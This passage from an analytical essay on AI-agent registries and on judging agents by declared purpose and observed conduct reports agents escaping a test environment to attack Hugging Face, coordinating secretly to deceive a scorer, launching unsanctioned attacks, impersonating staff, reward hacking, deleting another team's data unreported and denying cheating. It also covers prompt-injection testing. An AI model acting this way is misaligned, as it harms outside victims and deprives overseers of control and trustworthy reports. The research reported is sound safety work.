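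But the shop has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that operate a user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user, which is roughly how Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon. The bill gives agents a separate entrance, but the thief's agent can ignore it and come in with the human customers. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare figures that Hadfield and colleagues cite, so shops already have to sort visitors on a large scale. A shop that sorts badly will let in the thief's agent and make some human customers solve puzzles to prove they are human.

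A better reply to the problem of the hospital intruder is that even an attacker who needs nothing from the victim usually needs something from a lawful business, such as computing power or a way to receive money. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents might have to provide identification and other information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials. If businesses refused agents that didn't provide it, they could hinder an attack on a hospital that has no registry of its own. In the terms of the example, refusal raises G for the intruder from zero to something substantial, so staying unregistered puts it at a disadvantage.

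An attacker can still look for businesses that don't ask. Hadfield and colleagues admit that strict limits on payments might drive agents towards cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks and no way to reverse a transaction. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer also doesn't need to rent chips. The refusals would therefore make attacks harder, probably most of all for people with little money or skill, but they would hardly hinder a well-equipped state intelligence service.

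The Senate bill could also make attacks somewhat easier. Platforms would have to build and maintain interfaces for outside agents, and Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much these would add to the ways attackers could break in. Platforms could set security standards for the interfaces, but they would still have more to protect.

### Well-meaning owners of misaligned agents

The last row of the table is the same as the first because an owner who doesn't know that an agent is misaligned has every reason to register it. If 1 in 100 of the 900 honest owners in the example had such an agent, the registry would contain 9 misaligned agents and only 4 malicious ones. A rule that admitted all registered agents and no others would admit all 9 misaligned agents.

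The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, a well-known company that already had a legal department and an address. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

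The June draft wouldn't have required OpenAI to register those agents, because they weren't acting for any user on a platform. If OpenAI had registered them anyway, the entry would have been accurate, but the attack could still have happened. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping control are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. The escape from OpenAI's test environment is a reason to doubt that such limits always hold.

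Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible. If the agents had carried identifiers, Hugging Face could have known whom to contact on the day it noticed them. But agents that have broken out of a test may no longer carry their identifiers, and a victim can't rely on an identifier that an agent can remove.

Owners who can be found are also easier to sue. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, planned a narrower bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

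Liability could change the last row of the table. An owner who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to look for them, and one who finds a 1 in 1,000 chance of £500,000 of damage would count an expected cost of £500. If half of that cost arose only because registration made the owner traceable, registering would still leave the owner £550 better off, instead of £800, and the owner would have some reason to fix the agent. An owner who never looks for mistakes would register without counting this cost. A bond would at least leave some money for the victim, though £10,000 would cover little of the cost of rebuilding a hospital's computer systems.

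The Senate bill doesn't settle who should pay for these losses. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should pay if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected. Another bill in Warner's package is the main one aimed at preventing misalignment. It would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner.

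### Who runs the registry

A registry also gives power to whoever can remove a company from it. Under the Senate draft, a company that lost its registration could lose access to every large platform at once. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies, so the FTC may lack some of the independence the registration scheme relies on. An administration could use the registry to punish a provider it disliked, perhaps by finding a minor breach of a vague duty, such as the duty to act with ordinary care.

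Private registries would avoid that problem, but they depend on fees from the providers they judge. The Senate draft forbids the FTC from recognising a certifier that is owned by a single provider or platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier with three large customers could pass this test and still be afraid to lose any of them.

Hadfield and colleagues would start with voluntary use of existing technical standards, which needs no new law or government body. If a shop trusted one registry and a bank trusted another, a provider removed from one registry could still deal with the business that trusted the other. Registration would be a less reliable signal, though, because a malicious owner could look for the registry with the weakest checks.

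## Judging agents by declared purpose and observed conduct

A registry could record an agent's declared purpose as well as its owner. Capability specifications omit this purpose, and engineers have begun to design systems that use it to decide what an agent may do. Other researchers ignore these declarations and observe how agents behave on set tasks. Both methods can distinguish agents with identical functions, but declarations may be false, and tests cover only the situations their designers chose.

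### A manifest that limits what an agent can do

When someone asks an agent to summarise a project's results, an ordinary operating system gives the agent's program general powers to open files, use the network and start other programs. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the Chinese company Tencent, describes an operating system that would start from the task instead. The system is only a concept so far, with no measurements of how well it works.

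The agent would get its powers in five steps:

1. Before it starts, the agent submits a manifest, which is a structured declaration of what the task needs. The manifest lists the documents the agent will read, the places it will write to, the web addresses it will contact, its tools and models, and the actions that need a person's approval.
2. A component called Weaver compares the manifest with the agent's code and rejects code that uses anything undeclared.
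3. Weaver builds an isolated environment, the capsule, which contains only the declared functions. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the capsule has no function for using it.
4. When the agent asks to do something outside the capsule, a component called the Logic Shutter checks the request against the manifest, the agent's remaining budget and its earlier requests. It also records the decision.
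5. A gateway carries out the approved action. The gateway holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never sees them.

The household's manifest could name one shop and one delivery address, set a weekly limit of £90, and require approval for every payment. If a stranger planted an instruction on the shop's website to send forty phones somewhere else, the agent could not change the delivery address.

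A short list of functions is much more informative under AgenticOS than on an ordinary computer, where an agent that can run code can soon write the functions it lacks. AgenticOS doesn't let agents start arbitrary programs, and a new skill has to pass testing and review before any agent can use it. If the isolation works, the manifest is an upper limit on what the agent can do.

Information could still leak through a series of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential table, summarising it and sending the summary to a customer. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose labelling data by its source, restricting where each kind may go, and asking a person to approve the riskiest transfers. They expect the several checks on every action to take time, and existing software to need changes before it can run in a capsule.

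### What a false manifest can obtain

An author might declare that an agent analyses data when its code also scans networks and looks for passwords. Weaver would reject many such programs but not all of them, because no method can predict the behaviour of every program. The capsule limits the damage from those Weaver misses and leaves the author little to gain from lying, because an agent that declared only data analysis has no function for scanning a network.

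A lie about the reason for a task is more useful. The thief could submit a manifest for an agent that logs in to a shop, orders forty phones and sends them to the rented address, supposedly to equip a sales team. The agent would do exactly what the manifest describes, and no check of its code could reveal that the sales team doesn't exist.

Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and policies come from trusted managers. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own agents, but the assumption fails when a thief owns the computer and therefore manages it. Their name for the system, "intent filter", overstates what it does, since it compares actions with a declaration and can't check whether the declaration is honest.

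### A profile of the agent's job

An agent can have permission for an action but take it for the wrong reason. Suppose an employee asks a payroll agent what a colleague earns. A manifest that lets the agent read salary records might well allow this. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing such a request with an intent profile, a structured summary of what the agent is for.

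At Microsoft, where Copty and colleagues work, they had a language model write each agent's profile from three sources:

- organisational intent, meaning the company's policies and legal obligations
- role intent, meaning the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does
- developer intent, meaning the purpose expressed in the agent's instructions, tools and workflows

If the sources conflict, company policy overrides the role, and the role overrides the developer's settings. The user's request isn't a source, because the user may be mistaken or hostile. The profile covers the agent's mission, its permitted tasks, the conditions for using its tools and data, and what it must refuse.

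Let P be the profile, $a_t$ what the agent does at step t, and $h_t$ the context at that step. C equals 1 if the action fits the profile and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes T steps preserves its intent when

$$C(a_t, h_t, P) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

A single step that doesn't fit the agent's declared purpose is a violation, but a malicious request isn't one if the agent refuses it. Nobody can compute C perfectly, so Copty and colleagues use language models to estimate it.

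Judging each agent against its profile means the same action can be right for one agent and wrong for another. Copty and colleagues give the example of analysing a message that contains a planted malicious instruction, which is part of a security agent's job but not a travel agent's. The table gives some invented examples.

| Request | Household's shopping agent | Hospital's security-testing agent | Payroll agent |
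|---|---|---|---|
| Order food for £80 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Look for weak passwords on the hospital's network | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Read a salary to prepare a payslip | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Read a salary to satisfy a colleague's curiosity | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The payroll agent would use the same function for both salary requests, so a capability specification can't explain why only one is acceptable.

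### How well the profiles worked

To test the profiles, Copty and colleagues built a benchmark with four kinds of request. A benign request fits the agent's job. An out-of-scope request is innocent but falls outside the job. An abusive request is a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else, and a malicious one contains an explicit attack.

The researchers fixed each sample's agent, action, label and difficulty before a language model wrote the text, so that the model couldn't choose the labels. Automatic checks removed 11 of the 1,000 drafts and a second model rejected 102, leaving 887 samples for 35 agents. The researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found 98% correctly labelled.

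A third model then tried to label the samples without seeing the answers. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of samples given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of samples deserving a label that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| What the model saw | Average | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
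|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| The request, plus the original policies and settings | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| The request, plus the profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The profile was drawn from the original policies and settings, but these barely helped until a model had organised them into explicit rules. The profile helped most with out-of-scope requests, which look innocent and are wrong only because they fall outside the agent's job. The model had previously classified many of them as benign. However, the benchmark's policies were short invented texts. A real company's policies may be spread over dozens of documents that contradict one another, and a profile drawn from them could be worse.

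The second experiment used AgentDojo, a test suite from other researchers in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, so the labels don't depend on a language model. Copty and colleagues collected 10,536 runs by four agents, including 2,480 successful attacks. They compared their detector with AlignmentCheck, which checks an agent's actions against the user's request instead of a profile.

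The detector with the profile caught 93.3% of the successful attacks, and AlignmentCheck caught 91.2%. But only 75.9% of the profile detector's alarms were correct, compared with 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's. The profile detector caught roughly 50 more attacks than AlignmentCheck and raised more than 600 more false alarms.

Those figures depend on a cutoff. Each detector gives a run a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as an alarm. They also calculated how often a detector scored a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen run of any other kind. The profile detector did so 94.9% of the time and AlignmentCheck 90.9%. A company could therefore raise the profile detector's cutoff to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss some attacks.

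False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where successful attacks are much rarer than in the experiment. If 1 run in 1,000 contained a successful attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 1% of the profile detector's alarms at the original cutoff would be correct. The true figure might be higher, because ordinary work may set off the detector less often than failed attacks do. Nearly all the experiment's runs without a successful attack were failed attacks, and only 97 contained no attack.

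In a third experiment, a model used the profile to rewrite or block requests before they reached the agent. The agent fully refused 85% of out-of-scope requests, up from 49%, and 66% of malicious ones, up from 44%. About a third of malicious requests still got at least partial help. The agent also completed fewer benign requests, 91% instead of 97%, which tripled the failure rate for honest users. The agents' answers were simulated, so real agents might do better or worse.

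All three experiments assume that the policies and settings behind the profile are genuine. A gang with a romance-scam agent would write a profile that permits befriending strangers and asking them for money. The detector would then raise an alarm if the agent warned a victim. Because the detector flags departures from the owner's purpose, whatever it is, an official who wanted to use a profile would need evidence from someone other than the owner, such as a hospital's signed permission for a security test.

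### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI had an honest purpose when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was to measure how well they could hack. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and used their unapproved message board to look for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. No person had ordered the attack, so hacking laws that require a guilty mind are hard to apply to it.

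The agents were supposed to exploit computer flaws within the exercise, but doing so outside it was an intrusion. An intent profile listing the permitted targets would have classed the attack as a violation, but somebody would still have had to stop the agents in time. A manifest that granted no network access would have helped only if the isolation held. Zhao and colleagues assume that isolation holds, but it failed in OpenAI's case.

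METR investigated the incident with another research group, Redwood Research. In *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel (2026) interviewed one of the three investigators under the headline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

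The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested for this behaviour directly in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, as the developers had asked the agents in the real incidents. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its attacks included supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempted rather than what a customer would see.

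AISI used another model to simulate everything outside the agent, so nobody could get hurt. Other tests of conduct have affected outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026, connected with an outside company's alignment evaluation, in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data. Tests of whether an agent respects authorisation therefore have to stay on systems whose owners have agreed to them.

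### Harm from harmless instructions

OpenAI had given its agents a hacking task, but *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with ordinary office and computer tasks. These were computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In one example, a user asked for an account with restricted access. While setting it up, the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, which made the machine easier to break into.

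Jones and colleagues began with tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark. For each task, a language model generated a description of an accident that could plausibly result and a small change of wording that might make it more likely. Other models removed any wording that included a request for harm or that no real user would write. That left 361 instructions based on 66 tasks.

An agent then carried out each instruction, and an evaluating model checked the record for harm. If the agent had done no harm, a model reworded the instruction and the agent tried again, up to ten times. Each revision had to pass the same checks for realism and harmlessness. For two of the agents, Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had led to no harm in five runs with the original wording.

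| Agent | Instructions about the operating system that led to harm | Instructions involving several applications that led to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |

Claude 4.5 Opus, a more capable model, did harm on about 86% of a smaller sample of 120 instructions. The evaluator rated Haiku's harm as high or critical on about one instruction in ten.

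These figures are far higher than the rate at which users would run into harm, because they measure whether a search of up to ten rounds found a wording that led to it. Suppose each attempt had an independent 12% chance of ending in harm. The chance of at least one harmful outcome in ten attempts would be

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$$

which is close to Haiku's result for the operating system. The real attempts weren't independent, since each revision built on earlier failures, so 12% isn't an estimate of the everyday rate either. The evaluator also made mistakes. When people checked a selection of the harms it had reported, they confirmed 79.5%.

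In a follow-up experiment that involved no search, the researchers gave seven other agents 117 instructions that people had confirmed led to harm, trying each instruction three times per agent. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the instructions led to harm at least once. These aren't rates for everyday use, because all 117 instructions had already caused harm with another agent, but they show that the accidents weren't peculiar to one model.

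Many of the accidents happened because the user had left something unsaid. Vague requests to clean up, for example, led agents to delete too much. A person who asks an assistant to tidy a folder expects it to keep anything that looks important, but Jones and colleagues found that leading agents don't reliably preserve data or limit their changes unless told to. Even an honest user's instruction is therefore an incomplete declaration of purpose. An official who read these instructions in advance would have had no reason to refuse them.

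Reports from ordinary users suggest that such accidents happen outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from programmers' forums and similar sites. A language model classified 121 of them as severe and 237 as involving unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong, because people seldom post about an agent that did what they asked.

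### Different conduct on the same tasks

To compare agents fairly, a tester has to give them the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan did this for its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. One part of the tracker measures how often agents cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. A cheating agent tampers with the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task, or crosses a boundary to finish it. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

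Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times. The table lists some of the models and the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
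| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A list of functions would not show these differences. An agent uses the same function to delete rubbish as to delete another team's work, and any agent in the storage scenario needs that function to do the job. The tracker is good evidence against the broadest claim about specifications, that no inspection of a finished system can separate helpful agents from harmful ones, because watching agents work reveals large differences in disposition.

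The results are less precise than the table suggests. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank may be due to chance, though chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It sells private evaluations to developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

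A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's conduct, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% and a newer Claude Opus cheated far less than an older one. A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less. The OpenAI model with the lowest cheating rate is a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which attacked out-of-bounds targets in AISI's simulations. These two results are compatible because the model versions and tests were different, but no one could have predicted either from the other.

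The tracker also measures how agents treat a task, and the task itself can be criminal. An agent that never cheats on its tasks would work reliably for a thief.

### Why cheating is hard to measure

Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or language models to decide whether an agent has cheated, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds a known shortcut into each task so that a program can detect whether the agent took it. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but may miss an agent that finds a different one.

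Asking an agent about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. An agent's account of its own conduct, like an owner's declaration of purpose, may therefore be false.

An agent's environment also affects how often it cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. Improving the environment may therefore be easier for a deployer than finding a more honest model. But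 a published cheating rate describes the agent in the tester's environment and may not hold in the buyer's.

### What a low cheating rate can predict

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that the tracker should be taken seriously because a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when more is. This argument has some experimental support. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to distrust a model.

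A low cheating rate is much weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high rate is that it is unsafe. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that some models that hardly ever cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. According to the paper, training seems to suppress cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. Owners will often want agents for tasks that are harder than the test.

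An agent may also behave differently around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

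The cheating carried over to new work. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal any of this, and more than a thousand agents were exchanging messages before the attack on Hugging Face.

Very rare behaviour is a problem for any test. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 500 runs is

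$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.05$$

so 19 tests out of 20 would find nothing. A company that ran the agent a million times a year would have about 100 disasters.
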